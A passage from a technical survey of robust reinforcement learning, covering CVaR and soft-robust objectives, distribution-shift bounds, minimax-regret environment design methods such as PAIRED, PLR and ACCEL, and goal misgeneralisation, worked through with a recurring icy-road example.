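The algorithm sorts single episodes, so an unlucky episode in an easy environment can count among the worst. It closely matches CVaR over environments only when chance has little effect on the return within each environment.

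The main test was a simulated one-legged hopper. Under ordinary policies, each trained with a single torso mass of 3, 6 or 9, the hopper fell over when the mass was even slightly different. A policy trained by EPOpt on masses spread around 6 did well over the whole range from 3 to 9. Rajeswaran and colleagues then varied the mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia together, and tested the policies on a grid of combinations.

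| Training | Mean return | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One average body | 1710 | 414 | 352 |
| Varied bodies, all episodes | 3224 | 1354 | 1198 |
| Varied bodies, worst 50% | 3122 | 1196 | 984 |
| Varied bodies, worst 20% | 3097 | 1833 | 1527 |
| Varied bodies, worst 10% | 3063 | 2848 | 1618 |
| Varied bodies, worst 5% | 2889 | 2633 | 1662 |

Varying the body during training nearly doubled the mean return. Training on only the worst 10% of episodes then lowered the mean by 5% but more than doubled the 10th percentile. The 5th percentile improved much less. Narrowing further to the worst 5% lowered both the mean and the 10th percentile, perhaps because each update then used only about a dozen episodes. Training on the worst 50% also gave poorer returns at the low end than training on all episodes, so a smaller $\alpha$ did not always make the policy more robust.

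In another experiment, the torso mass stayed at 6 throughout training while the other three settings varied. The policy still coped with a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when the mass had varied too. Varying the other settings thus gave some protection against changes in mass.

EPOpt can also update its distribution over models by Bayes' rule after each episode in the target environment. Rajeswaran and colleagues started with a distribution far from the target's mass and friction. The agent could hop without falling after five target episodes and had a good policy after 11, while ordinary training from scratch would have needed more than 20,000. The target was another simulated hopper that differed only in mass and friction, so one of the candidate models matched it exactly, which is unlikely with a real robot.

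### Weighting the mean and CVaR

A small $\alpha$ leaves most of the prior out of the calculation. Lobo and colleagues therefore maximise a weighted average, the soft-robust objective:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb E_M\bigl[G_M(\pi)\bigr]+\lambda\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\bigl[G_M(\pi)\bigr].$$

With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.5$, the short road scores 3.5, the long road 6 and probing 6.4. The driver probes for any $\lambda$ below about 0.64, but would take the long road at this $\alpha$ if using CVaR alone.

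This objective also corresponds to an ambiguity set. The adversary may multiply the probability of each environment by anything from $1-\lambda$ to $1-\lambda+\lambda/\alpha$, so $\lambda$ limits how far it can lower the probability of good environments. Here $1-\lambda$ is 0.5, so the probability of a dry road is at least 0.35 and the probability of ice is at most 0.65.

Lobo and colleagues assume that the unknown environment stays the same throughout. Many earlier methods in effect redraw the transition model at every step, which makes planning easier but leaves the agent nothing to learn. For example, a patient's condition during chemotherapy is evidence of how that patient responds to the drug, but it helps in choosing later doses only if the response stays the same.

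Keeping the environment fixed also removes a bias called the optimiser's curse. A planner that picks the policy with the highest estimated return tends to pick one whose return it has overestimated. Lobo and colleagues prove that maximising the average over fixed environments ($\lambda=0$) predicts the return correctly on average, if the real model comes from the prior. With any positive $\lambda$, the real return is on average at least as high as predicted. In a small MDP with five states and three actions, planning with raw frequencies gave real returns clearly below the predictions on average, and redrawing the model narrowed the gap only slightly.

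The drawback is that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard even for $\lambda=0$, because the policy has to use one rule for each state that suits several models at once. *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models of the parameters* (Steimle et al., 2021) reports that exact methods for this problem had until then been limited to small MDPs.

### Nested confidence sets

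Independence between states makes the problem much easier. In *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Xu and Mannor (2010) let the designer describe the unknown quantities by a series of nested sets, each with a minimum probability of containing them. The agent then maximises its expected return under the worst distribution that satisfies these minimums.

Take the three-state example again, in which action $a_1$ leads to the good state with probability $p$ and $a_2$ does so with probability $1-p$. Suppose the designer is certain that $p$ lies between 0.3 and 0.8, at least 90% sure that it is above 0.6, and at least 50% sure that it is above 0.7. If the agent always chooses $a_1$, the worst distribution puts as much probability as possible on low values:

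$$0.5\times0.7+0.4\times0.6+0.1\times0.3=0.62.$$

The average value of $p$ therefore lies between 0.62 and 0.8. When the designer knew only that $p$ was between 0.3 and 0.8, the best guaranteed expected return with $\gamma=0.9$ was 2.37, and the designer had to toss a coin between the actions to get it. With the additional probabilities, the coin toss is unnecessary, because always choosing $a_1$ guarantees 2.94.

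Xu and Mannor show that the problem reduces to an ordinary robust MDP in this way, so a planner can solve it in polynomial time under mild conditions. Yu and Xu restate the key step in *Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes* (2015). The probability of any path is a product of transition probabilities, one for each state along it. If the unknowns in different states are independent, the expected value of this product equals the product of the expected values, so only the average of each unknown affects the expected return. The set of distributions becomes a set of possible averages, which the planner can use in the robust Bellman equation.

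The reduction works only if each return to a state counts as a visit to a new state with a new draw, so it has the same drawback as rectangularity. If the surface at the start of the road is independent of the surface further on, a driver who probes loses 1 and learns nothing useful. The method suits problems with separate unknowns, such as the failure rates of unrelated machines, better than problems with one hidden context.

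Nested sets also cannot describe a quantity that is probably either near 0.3 or near 0.8. Yu and Xu allow separate sets for the two possibilities, as well as constraints on means and variances. In their simulations of machine replacement and path planning, the resulting policies outperformed nominal, robust and nested-set policies. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) combines such constraints with a limit on the distance from a distribution estimated from data. *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust MDPs* (2020) develops faster methods for sets based on Wasserstein distance.

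### Robustness to a wrong belief during an episode

An agent that estimates its context from experience can get the estimate wrong. *Group Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Latent Variables* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) guards against such errors with a model called the GDR-MDP, in which tasks belong to groups and the agent maintains a belief over the groups. The agent plans for the worst belief within a chosen distance of its own.

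Suppose the driver is in either a warm region, where 10% of mornings are icy, or a cold one, where 60% are. If the driver gives the warm region a probability of 0.6, the overall probability of ice is 0.3. An adversary who may move 0.2 of the probability does less damage by moving it between regions than between road surfaces:

| What the adversary may do | Highest probability of ice | Return from probing |
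|---|---|---|
| Move 0.2 between regions | 0.4 | 7.4 |
| Move 0.2 between surfaces | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| Choose the region | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| Choose the surface | 1 | 5 |

Xu and colleagues prove that the guaranteed value with groups is at least as high as in the other three cases. The guarantee is higher because the adversary is weaker, so it does not mean that the policy performs better in reality. It also depends on the frequencies within each group being right. If the cold region actually has ice on 90% of mornings, the group adversary cannot represent the error.

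Xu and colleagues train deep networks by replacing the next belief in each update with the worst nearby belief, which they find by small gradient steps. They tested the method on a simulated lander whose engines may be swapped, a running cheetah with one failed joint, and a three-against-two football game with different player types. Moving probability between individual tasks instead of groups of tasks made training unstable for the lander and the cheetah.

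In the football and cheetah tasks, the group method performed better than both robust and ordinary baselines when the agent's belief contained errors. The lander results were more mixed and varied a lot between runs. In the cheetah task, increasing the permitted shift to 0.2 helped, but training easily became unstable at 0.25 and above. The experiments added errors to the agent's belief about known groups of tasks, so they do not show how the agent would respond to a new kind of failure.

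### Preparing for several sizes of shift

All these methods require the designer to decide in advance how wrong the prior may be. In *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Ajay, Gupta and colleagues postpone this decision until the agent is in use. They train several meta-policies, which adapt to a new task over a few episodes. They train the first only for the training distribution of tasks, and each later one for the worst distribution within a larger distance of it.

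For shifts within the range of the training tasks, the adversary changes how often each task appears. For larger shifts, a network learns a compressed description of the tasks, and the adversary generates new tasks by moving away from typical descriptions. In a navigation task for a four-legged robot, this produced targets outside the circle that contained all the training targets.

At test time, the agent uses Thompson sampling to choose among the meta-policies. It tries the ones that seem most promising given the returns so far, and gradually settles on the best. The method does not solve the zero-shot problem, because it needs experience at test time to make this choice. The experiments allowed 250 trials of several episodes each.

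Ajay and colleagues compared their method with RL², VariBAD and a related method, HyperX, giving each the same 250 trials for further training. On four simulated tasks of moving, locating and pushing, their method matched or beat all three. Its advantage grew as the test distribution moved further from the training distribution, although its returns also fell. It did not lose performance on the training distribution.

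A simplified theory explains why the size of the shift matters. An agent has to find a hidden goal, and training concentrates on a small part of the possible locations. Suppose the agent prepares for a small shift that is $r$ times the real one. Ajay and colleagues show that its additional regret can then be at least a constant times

$$\sqrt r+\frac1{\sqrt r}-2.$$

The expression is 0.12 when the agent prepares for a shift that is too large or too small by a factor of two, 0.5 for a factor of four and 8.1 for a factor of a hundred. If meta-policies are trained for shift levels of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, any shift in that range is within a factor of two of one of those levels. The theory is about regret, but the algorithm trains for the task distribution with the lowest return. The two criteria differ when the best achievable return varies between tasks.

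### A bound for a shifted distribution

Even without special training, a designer can limit how much worse a policy will do when the distribution over environments changes. Let $\ell(c)$ be the policy's loss in environment $c$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let $p$ be the training distribution and $g$ the test distribution, and let the risk be the average loss. Then

$$\mathbb E_g[\ell]\;\le\;\mathbb E_p[\ell]+\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,p)}.$$

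To derive this, pick any $\lambda>0$ (unrelated to the soft-robust weight) and define a new distribution $p_\lambda(c)=p(c)\,e^{\lambda\ell(c)}/Z$, where $Z=\mathbb E_p[e^{\lambda\ell}]$ makes the probabilities sum to one. A KL divergence is never negative, so

$$0\le\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,p_\lambda)=\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,p)-\lambda\,\mathbb E_g[\ell]+\ln Z.$$

Hoeffding's lemma states that $\ln Z\le\lambda\,\mathbb E_p[\ell]+\lambda^2/8$ for a loss between 0 and 1. Substituting this and dividing by $\lambda$ gives

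$$\mathbb E_g[\ell]\le\mathbb E_p[\ell]+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,p)}{\lambda}+\frac\lambda8.$$

The right-hand side is smallest when $\lambda=\sqrt{8\,\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,p)}$, and the last two terms then add up to the square root in the bound.

For the road example, let the loss be one minus the return divided by 10. The short road has a loss of 0 if dry and 1 if icy, so its risk equals the probability of ice. If ice rises from 30% to 50%, the risk rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The KL divergence is

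$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.3}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.7}\approx0.087,$$

and the bound is $0.3+\sqrt{0.087/2}\approx0.509$, only slightly above the true value.

The bound is much looser for the other policies. After the change, probing has a true risk of 0.30 and a bound of 0.43, while the long road has a true risk of 0.40 and a bound of 0.61. The added term is the same for every policy, so the bound ranks policies by training risk alone and gives no reason to choose a more cautious one. Multiplying the added term by the difference between a policy's highest and lowest loss corrects this. The bounds become 0.509 for the short road, 0.304 for probing and 0.4 for the long road.

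If the test distribution includes an environment that has zero probability in training, the KL divergence is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. The original bound is already useless at a divergence of 2, because the added term is then 1.

### Adding the error from limited data

Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025), in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, combine this bound with a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits how much worse a trained model does on new data than on its training data. Their method trains an image classifier and, at the same time, learns a distribution $\Pi$ over transformations of the images, such as rotations. Each transformation counts as an environment. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the risk under any test distribution whose KL divergence from $\Pi$ is at most $\rho$ is no more than

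$$\text{training risk}+\sqrt{\frac{K+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}+\sqrt{\frac\rho2}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of independent training examples. Training produces a distribution over models and environment distributions, and $K$ is the KL divergence between this distribution and one that the designer fixed before seeing the data.

The middle term can be small in image classification, for example 0.16 with $n=10{,}000$, $K=500$ and $\delta=0.05$. In reinforcement learning, one could treat each training level as an example, but then $n$ is usually far smaller. With the 200 levels of the usual Procgen protocol, the same $K$ gives 1.12, which is too large to be useful for a loss between 0 and 1. Keeping the term below 0.1 would require $K$ to be at most about 1, so training could hardly change the initial distribution. The designer would also need the policy's exact expected return in each level, not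 the return from one episode.

The bound also assumes that the test distribution is close to the learned distribution $\Pi$, and nobody can check this before deployment. Learning $\Pi$ can raise the bound, because the procedure can lower the training risk by shifting $\Pi$ towards easy environments. For the short road, reducing the frequency of ice in training from 30% to 10% lowers the training risk from 0.3 to 0.1. But if ice's real frequency is 50%, the KL bound rises from 0.509 to 0.605, because the training distribution is further from the real one.

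Matymov and colleagues add a penalty to keep $\Pi$ close to a fixed prior. They tested the method on coloured digits, where colour predicts the label in training but misleads at test time. Removing the penalty lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 67.5%. With the penalty, the method beat a standard method trained on two fixed environments, which scored 66.8%. However, the standard method reached 72.2% when the researchers picked better environments by hand.

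With rotated digits, worst-case accuracy rose from 65.8% with the standard method to 94.2% with the adaptive one. However, the standard method trained only on rotations of 0° and 90°, while the adaptive method learned a roughly uniform distribution over all the rotations, including those in the test. The experiment shows that having the test environments available during training helps, but it doesn't show robustness to unfamiliar ones. Matymov and colleagues acknowledge that the designer must still specify the possible transformations.

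## Minimax regret and environments chosen during training

Without its penalty, Matymov and colleagues' method can drift towards easy training environments. Reinforcement-learning methods that choose environments during training usually pick those where the agent still performs badly instead. How well this works depends on whether "badly" means a low return or a return well below the best possible in that environment.

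### Why a worst-case adversary makes tasks impossible

An adversary that minimises the agent's return does best by making the task impossible. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) let such an adversary place the walls of a small maze, and it produced mazes with unreachable goals. The agent gets the same return in these mazes whatever it does, so it learns nothing from them.

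Regret avoids this problem. A policy's regret, or optimality gap, in a single environment is the best achievable return minus the policy's own. In an impossible maze, even the best policy gets zero return, so the regret is zero and an adversary that maximises regret gets no reward for building the maze. The minimax-regret policy minimises the largest regret over all environments.

Suppose the road in the driving example may also be flooded, so that both roads return 0 and probing returns −1.

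| Policy | Regret if dry | Regret if icy | Regret if flooded | Largest regret | Worst return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short road | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Long road | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Short road 40% of the time, otherwise long | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Probe, then take the better road | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Without floods, the long road ranks first under the worst-case criterion. With floods, the short and long roads tie, and probing ranks below them because it carries a penalty of 1 even when nothing helps. Each policy's largest regret is the same with or without floods, and probing has the smallest. No mixture of the three policies has a largest regret below 1.

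Minimax regret, like maximising the worst-case return, ignores how often each environment occurs, so the driver probes no matter how rare ice is. Dennis and colleagues trace minimax regret to Leonard Savage's work in decision theory. They identify maximising the worst-case return with Abraham Wald's maximin principle, and drawing environments uniformly with Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats cases as equally likely when nothing distinguishes them.

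They also prove that if some policy succeeds in every environment where success is possible, then every minimax-regret policy does too. The result assumes that every outcome is clearly a success or a failure, meaning that returns within each class differ by less than the gap between the classes. A policy that succeeds wherever possible always lands in the same class as the best outcome, so its regret is always smaller than the gap. A policy that fails in a solvable environment has a regret at least as large as the gap, so it cannot be a minimax-regret policy.

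The other two rules lack this property. If one policy returns 0 in both of two environments, and another returns 100 in one and −1 in the other, the worst-case criterion picks the first policy, which never succeeds, because its worst return is higher. Maximising the average can fail too. Suppose a cautious policy returns 75 in each of five environments, while each of five specialists returns 100 in four environments and 0 in the fifth, with a different failure environment for each specialist. Whatever the probabilities of the environments, at least one specialist averages 80 or more, so maximising the average never picks the cautious policy, which always succeeds.

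A low return can still be a useful signal if the designer removes impossible environments first. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) trained agents to play Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. It generated 6,000 kitchens and used a path-finding algorithm to check that each was workable. In all five unseen test kitchens, agents trained in the kitchens with the lowest returns cooperated better with a simulated human than agents trained in those with the highest estimated regret. The comparison used only three training runs, and poor regret estimates may explain part of the difference.

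### Unsupervised environment design

Dennis and colleagues call the general problem unsupervised environment design. The designer supplies an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, but does not specify a distribution over them. A teacher algorithm sets the parameters, and a student agent trains in the resulting environment. The parameters correspond to the context in a contextual MDP, but they may also change from step to step, as when an adversary keeps pushing a robot.

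The teacher is a function $\Lambda$ that takes the student's current policy $\pi$ and returns a distribution over parameter settings. Domain randomisation is the special case where $\Lambda$ ignores $\pi$. Dennis and colleagues prove that, in finite problems, almost any reasonable ranking of deterministic policies amounts to maximising the average return under some $\Lambda$. The ranking only has to place one policy below another when the first policy's best outcome is worse than the second's worst, and treat policies as equal when they are certain to have the same outcome. The framework therefore assumes very little about the environments. The assumptions come from the parameters the designer leaves free and from the teacher's objective.

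If the teacher maximises the student's regret, the two play a zero-sum game. The best achievable return in an environment doesn't depend on the student, so the student lowers its regret by as much as it raises its return. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its own strategy. The teacher can't find an environment with more regret, so the student's average regret under the teacher's distribution, $v$, is also its largest regret in any environment. The student can't do better against this distribution, so every other policy has an average regret of at least $v$ and hence a regret of at least $v$ in some environment. The student's policy therefore has minimax regret.

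In the road example without floods, the student probes in equilibrium. Its regret is 1 on both surfaces, so the teacher gains nothing by changing the mix. Probing is the student's best response when 17% to 75% of training mornings are icy, so every mix in that range is an equilibrium. The teacher's frequencies only have to make the student probe, so they are not an estimate of how often real mornings are icy.

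### PAIRED

In a complicated maze, the best achievable return is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues' algorithm, PAIRED (protagonist antagonist induced regret environment design), estimates it with a second agent:

1. The teacher builds an environment. In the maze, it places the agent, then the goal, and then the obstacles one by one.
2. The student, which the paper calls the protagonist, plays several episodes there. So does a second agent, the antagonist.
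3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. It trains the teacher and the antagonist to raise this difference, and the protagonist to lower it.

The teacher gets no reward for an impossible maze, because the antagonist fails too. If faster solutions are rewarded more, the teacher gets the most reward for the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails, because the antagonist solves it fastest. As the protagonist improves, the teacher has to build harder mazes.

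The equilibrium argument treats the teacher and the antagonist as one player, so it requires them to choose their best joint response to the protagonist. Without this coordination, an equilibrium guarantees only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly.

Dennis and colleagues tested the agents on unfamiliar mazes, with five training runs per method. In the two hardest, Labyrinth and Maze, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% and 18% of trials. Agents trained against a worst-case adversary reached the goal in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained on random mazes never reached it.

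In another experiment, the teacher applied torques to the joints of a simulated hopper. Over 300 rounds, the teacher's maximum strength rose from a tenth of the agent's until the two were equal. At full strength, the worst-case adversary drove the hopper's return to zero and kept it there. The PAIRED teacher left the task feasible, and its agents coped better with unfamiliar masses and friction.

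### Prioritized Level Replay

PAIRED's teacher is hard to train because it places many obstacles before it gets feedback on whether the maze was useful. PLR, the algorithm introduced in *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020), takes levels from an existing generator and only selects which ones to repeat, so it doesn't need a learned teacher.

PLR gives each level a score after every episode there. The score is the average size of the errors in the agent's predictions of its own return. The errors are small on a level that the agent has mastered, and also on one where it always fails, because both outcomes are predictable. They are large on levels that the agent has only begun to solve. PLR then repeats level $i$ with probability

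$$P(i)=(1-\rho)\,\frac{\mathrm{rank}(i)^{-1/\beta}}{\sum_j \mathrm{rank}(j)^{-1/\beta}}+\rho\,\frac{c-C_i}{\sum_j(c-C_j)},$$

where the highest score has rank 1, $c$ counts the episodes so far and $C_i$ is the episode in which the agent last played level $i$. The second term favours levels that the agent has not played for a long time, since their scores come from an outdated policy. On Procgen, Jiang and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$ and $\rho=0.1$. The score term then gives the level in second place only 1/1,024 of the top level's weight, so about 90% of repeats go to the top level until its score changes. PLR beat uniform sampling only when it used both terms.

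Under the usual Procgen protocol, PLR raised the average test return by 28% over uniform sampling, with statistically significant gains in 10 of the 16 games. It raised the BigFish return from 3.7 to 10.9 but made almost no difference in Maze and Heist, the games where LEEP, the ensemble method for the epistemic POMDP, had helped most. This suggests that choosing training levels and acting randomly under uncertainty solve different problems. In a maze task with about four billion possible levels, PLR using only 6,000 of them beat uniform sampling over all of them.

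*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) extends PAIRED's theory to give PLR a robustness guarantee, which the original version lacked. In the new version, Robust PLR, the agent plays new random levels only so that the algorithm can score them, and it learns only from replayed levels. If the scores equal the true regret and training reaches an equilibrium, the agent has a minimax-regret policy.

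### ACCEL

Random sampling rarely produces a complicated level of the right difficulty. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, build such levels gradually. Their algorithm, ACCEL, trains the student on a stored high-regret level, makes a few random edits to that level, such as adding or removing a wall, and stores the new version if its estimated regret is also high. ACCEL assumes that a small edit changes the regret only a little, which is similar to the smoothness assumptions for contextual MDPs.

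ACCEL started from empty rooms and soon produced mazes with more walls and longer solutions than the other methods. After about 350 million steps of training, its agents solved close to 100% of the unseen test mazes, averaged over the middle half of the results. Robust PLR was second, at less than 80%.

Parker-Holder and colleagues also used ACCEL to train a two-legged walker on rough terrain. An earlier evolutionary method, POET, keeps a population of agents and discards terrains where the return falls outside a hand-picked range of 50 to 300. ACCEL reached terrain of comparable complexity in less than 0.05% of the steps POET used, with one agent and no such range.

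### Estimating regret

ACCEL and Robust PLR usually estimate regret with the positive value loss, which averages how far returns exceed the agent's predictions and counts shortfalls as zero. This differs from regret even when the predictions are perfect. For example, in a solvable one-step task where success gives a reward of 1 and the agent succeeds with probability $p$, the regret is $1-p$. If the agent correctly predicts an average return of $p$, a success exceeds the prediction by $1-p$ and happens with probability $p$, so the expected positive value loss is $p(1-p)$.

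| Success rate $p$ | True regret | Expected positive value loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

*No Regrets* (Rutherford et al., 2024) uses $p(1-p)$ itself as the score and calls it learnability. It is highest for levels that the agent solves half the time. Real predictions are far from perfect, and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) reports that Rutherford and colleagues found that the usual regret estimates correlate poorly with learnability.

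In JaxNav, a simulated navigation task, all the methods had similar average success rates. On the hardest levels, as measured by CVaR, agents trained by learnability did better than those trained by the usual regret estimates, for a wide range of $\alpha$. Rutherford and colleagues then gave the teacher a nearly exact measure of regret by using $1-p$ as the score and allowing only solvable levels. Agents trained this way did as well as those trained by learnability, which suggests that poor estimates had limited the regret methods. When unsolvable levels were allowed, the same score did badly, because $1-p$ is 1 on all of them.

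Learnability also has limitations. A solvable level that the agent never solves scores zero, even though its regret is as high as possible. If a level depends on a coin toss, it keeps the maximum score of 0.25 after the agent has nothing left to learn. A teacher that maximises learnability also no longer plays a zero-sum game with the student, so the equilibrium argument for minimax regret doesn't apply.

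In *TRACED*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2025) instead try to improve the regret estimate. Part of an agent's regret comes from misjudging what its actions will lead to, so they train a network to predict the next state and add its average prediction error to the positive value loss. They also give each level credit for helping the student on other levels. A level's "co-learnability" is how much the estimated regret of the levels replayed next falls, on average, after the student trains on that level. TRACED ranks levels by estimated regret plus a multiple of co-learnability, and otherwise follows ACCEL.

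On 12 unseen mazes, TRACED did better after 10,000 updates than ACCEL and the other baselines did after 20,000. Its training took 13.8 hours, compared with 26.6 for ACCEL's longer run. At 10,000 updates each, TRACED took 6% longer than ACCEL and had a 22% higher solve rate in relative terms. Cho and colleagues stopped at 10,000 updates because both methods began to oscillate in longer runs, so the advantage may depend on when training stops. The prediction error could also mislead the teacher in highly random environments, where the next state stays hard to predict however well the agent acts.

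### When regret can't fall any further

Even exact regret can stop being useful. The probing driver has a regret of 1 on both surfaces and can't reduce it, because it can't identify the surface without probing. Suppose there is also a third kind of morning, with a clear sign at the start, on which the driver makes an avoidable mistake and has a regret of 0.5. The teacher never chooses this morning, since 0.5 is less than 1. The driver already achieves minimax regret, so fixing the mistake would not improve it by that criterion.

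In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) show experimentally that learning can stall in this way. They define a stricter objective, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, whose solutions are minimax-regret policies that also act consistently with a Bayesian policy on every level, including those where regret is below the maximum. In the example, the driver would have to keep probing on ordinary mornings and stop losing the 0.5 when there is a sign. Their algorithm, ReMiDi, reaches such a policy if it converges, and in the experiments it kept improving after ordinary minimax-regret training had stalled.

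### When the curriculum distorts the student's beliefs

A teacher that repeats difficult cases also makes them seem more common than they are. If 60% of training mornings are icy but only 10% of real ones are, the student learns to probe, even though the short road is better on average in reality.

*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) calls this a curriculum-induced covariate shift. "Aleatoric" refers to randomness in the environment rather than the agent's lack of knowledge. The paper's method, SAMPLR, still lets the teacher choose useful cases, but trains the student on fictitious transitions corrected to match the real frequencies. In the road example, the teacher could arrange many icy mornings, but the student would still evaluate the short road as if 10% of mornings were icy. SAMPLR's policies outperformed those of methods without the correction.

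The correction requires a simulator that the designer can reset to any configuration, and knowledge of the real frequencies, which minimax regret does not need. A designer who trusts the 10% figure should correct for it, and the student will then take the short road. If the true frequency could be anything, the designer has no target for the correction, and probing protects the driver.

### Does training reach an equilibrium?

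The guarantees for PAIRED, Robust PLR and ACCEL apply only if training reaches an equilibrium. Monette, Letcher and colleagues argue in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) that PAIRED probably won't reach one, because both players are neural networks and gradient training is not generally guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in such games.

Their method, NCC, replaces the teacher's network with a list of probabilities $y$, one for each level in a finite set. If $s_i(\pi)$ is the student's regret in level $i$, the two players optimise

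$$\min_\pi\max_y\;\sum_i y_i\,s_i(\pi)+\alpha H(y),$$

where $H(y)=-\sum_i y_i\ln y_i$ is the entropy, which rewards the teacher for spreading its choices. For a fixed student, the teacher's best response is to make $y_i$ proportional to $e^{s_i/\alpha}$. With two levels whose regrets are 1 and 0.5, it chooses the harder one 73% of the time if $\alpha=0.5$ and 99% of the time if $\alpha=0.1$. The best response is unique and changes smoothly with the student, so a teacher that learns much faster than the student can keep up with it.

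Monette and colleagues prove that, under conditions on the networks and the rewards, training finds a point where neither player can improve much by small adjustments. This is weaker than minimax regret, because a much better policy may exist further away. The proof also requires a zero-sum score such as regret. The practical version of the algorithm instead uses a form of learnability that works for any return in a deterministic environment, and it drops some of the other conditions because it performed better without them. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the practical version, which beat earlier methods in two of three test environments.

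### Environments written as code

A teacher that moves walls can only produce more mazes. In Mitsides and colleagues' method, DiCode, a language model writes new environments as Python programs. The aim is to train an agent for Craftax, a large survival game, by giving it simpler or altered versions to practise on. A program can change the map, the starting equipment, the goal and rules such as how much damage an attack does, while the game's own engine runs the result. Each round has four steps:

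1. Pick an existing level that the agent solves at least half the time and whose variants so far are all too hard, with success rates below 25%. Among these, levels with higher learnability are more likely.
2. Give the language model a description of this level and the agent's success rates, and ask for a description of a new level.
3. Have the model turn the description into code.
4. Run the code briefly and discard it if it fails.

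The agent then trains on a mixture of new levels, old levels and the full game, which always makes up 20% of the steps. The agent gets a bonus for reaching a level's goal, worth at least twice its latest average return in the full game. Without this bonus, the agent collected easy rewards and ignored the goal, so the language model couldn't distinguish levels that were too hard from levels the agent wasn't trying to solve.

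DiCode's average return in Craftax was 17% higher than that of the best earlier method, and its agents sometimes won late-game fights that the other methods never won. This is evidence that a language model can find useful intermediate steps towards a known game. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar environments, because the agent practises in the full game throughout training.

### Goals that agree on most training levels

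Choosing environments by regret can also affect which goal an agent learns. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent remains competent in a new environment but behaves as if it had a goal the designer did not intend. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a mouse rewarded for reaching cheese in a maze. If the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner during training, the proxy goal "go to the corner" works almost as well as "go to the cheese", because the two goals lead to different behaviour only in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere.

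Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and one training maze in 1,000 is revealing. Suppose also that training stops at some policy whose average return is within 0.01 of the best. A policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average, so training could stop there. If 99% of the mazes in use are revealing, and ignoring the cheese reduces the return by 0.8 in each, the same policy loses about 0.79 on average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove in general that this can happen whenever the share of revealing levels in training is no larger than the permitted shortfall from the best average return. Approximately maximising average return therefore doesn't rule out such a policy, but the theorem doesn't show that training will find one.

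A regret-maximising teacher would choose the revealing mazes, where this policy's regret is 0.8. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the agent sees the whole maze, so one policy can be optimal in every maze and the minimax regret is zero. A policy within 0.01 of that minimum loses at most 0.01 in any maze, and so at most 0.01 on average under any distribution over the same mazes. The comparison somewhat favours minimax regret, because getting within 0.01 of the best in every maze is much harder than doing so on average. The result also requires a teacher that can produce revealing levels with correct rewards.

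The experiments used three small grid worlds and varied the share of revealing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten. The last column shows the approximate share needed for agents trained by domain randomisation to learn the intended goal.

| Grid world | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
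| Keys and Chests | Open chests with keys | Collect keys | 10% |

Robust PLR and ACCEL usually needed far fewer revealing levels, because they repeated the ones they came across. In Cheese in the Corner, all versions of both methods learned the intended goal when 1% of the levels were revealing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also gave ACCEL the exact best return for each level. This version was robust in all three grid worlds, even when only one level in 100,000 was revealing.

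With an ordinary estimate of regret, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation in Keys and Chests. The estimate used the agent's highest return so far on a level as the best possible return. The revealing levels had ten keys but only three chests, so the agent seldom got a high return on them by chance, and the estimated regret was too low. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test learnability, which could have a similar problem. A mouse that always goes to the corner never reaches cheese placed elsewhere, so those mazes would have zero learnability.

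When the training distribution contained no revealing levels, Robust PLR had none to repeat. ACCEL could still prevent the mistake, but only if its edits could create such levels, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner.

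## What experiments show about the number and variety of training environments

A level generator can supply as many training environments as the designer wants, but the agent needs time to practise in each one. While the standard benchmarks used the same environments for training and testing, researchers could not tell how many environments an agent needs, because an agent that memorised good moves scored as well as one that had learned to play.

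### Test return and the number of levels

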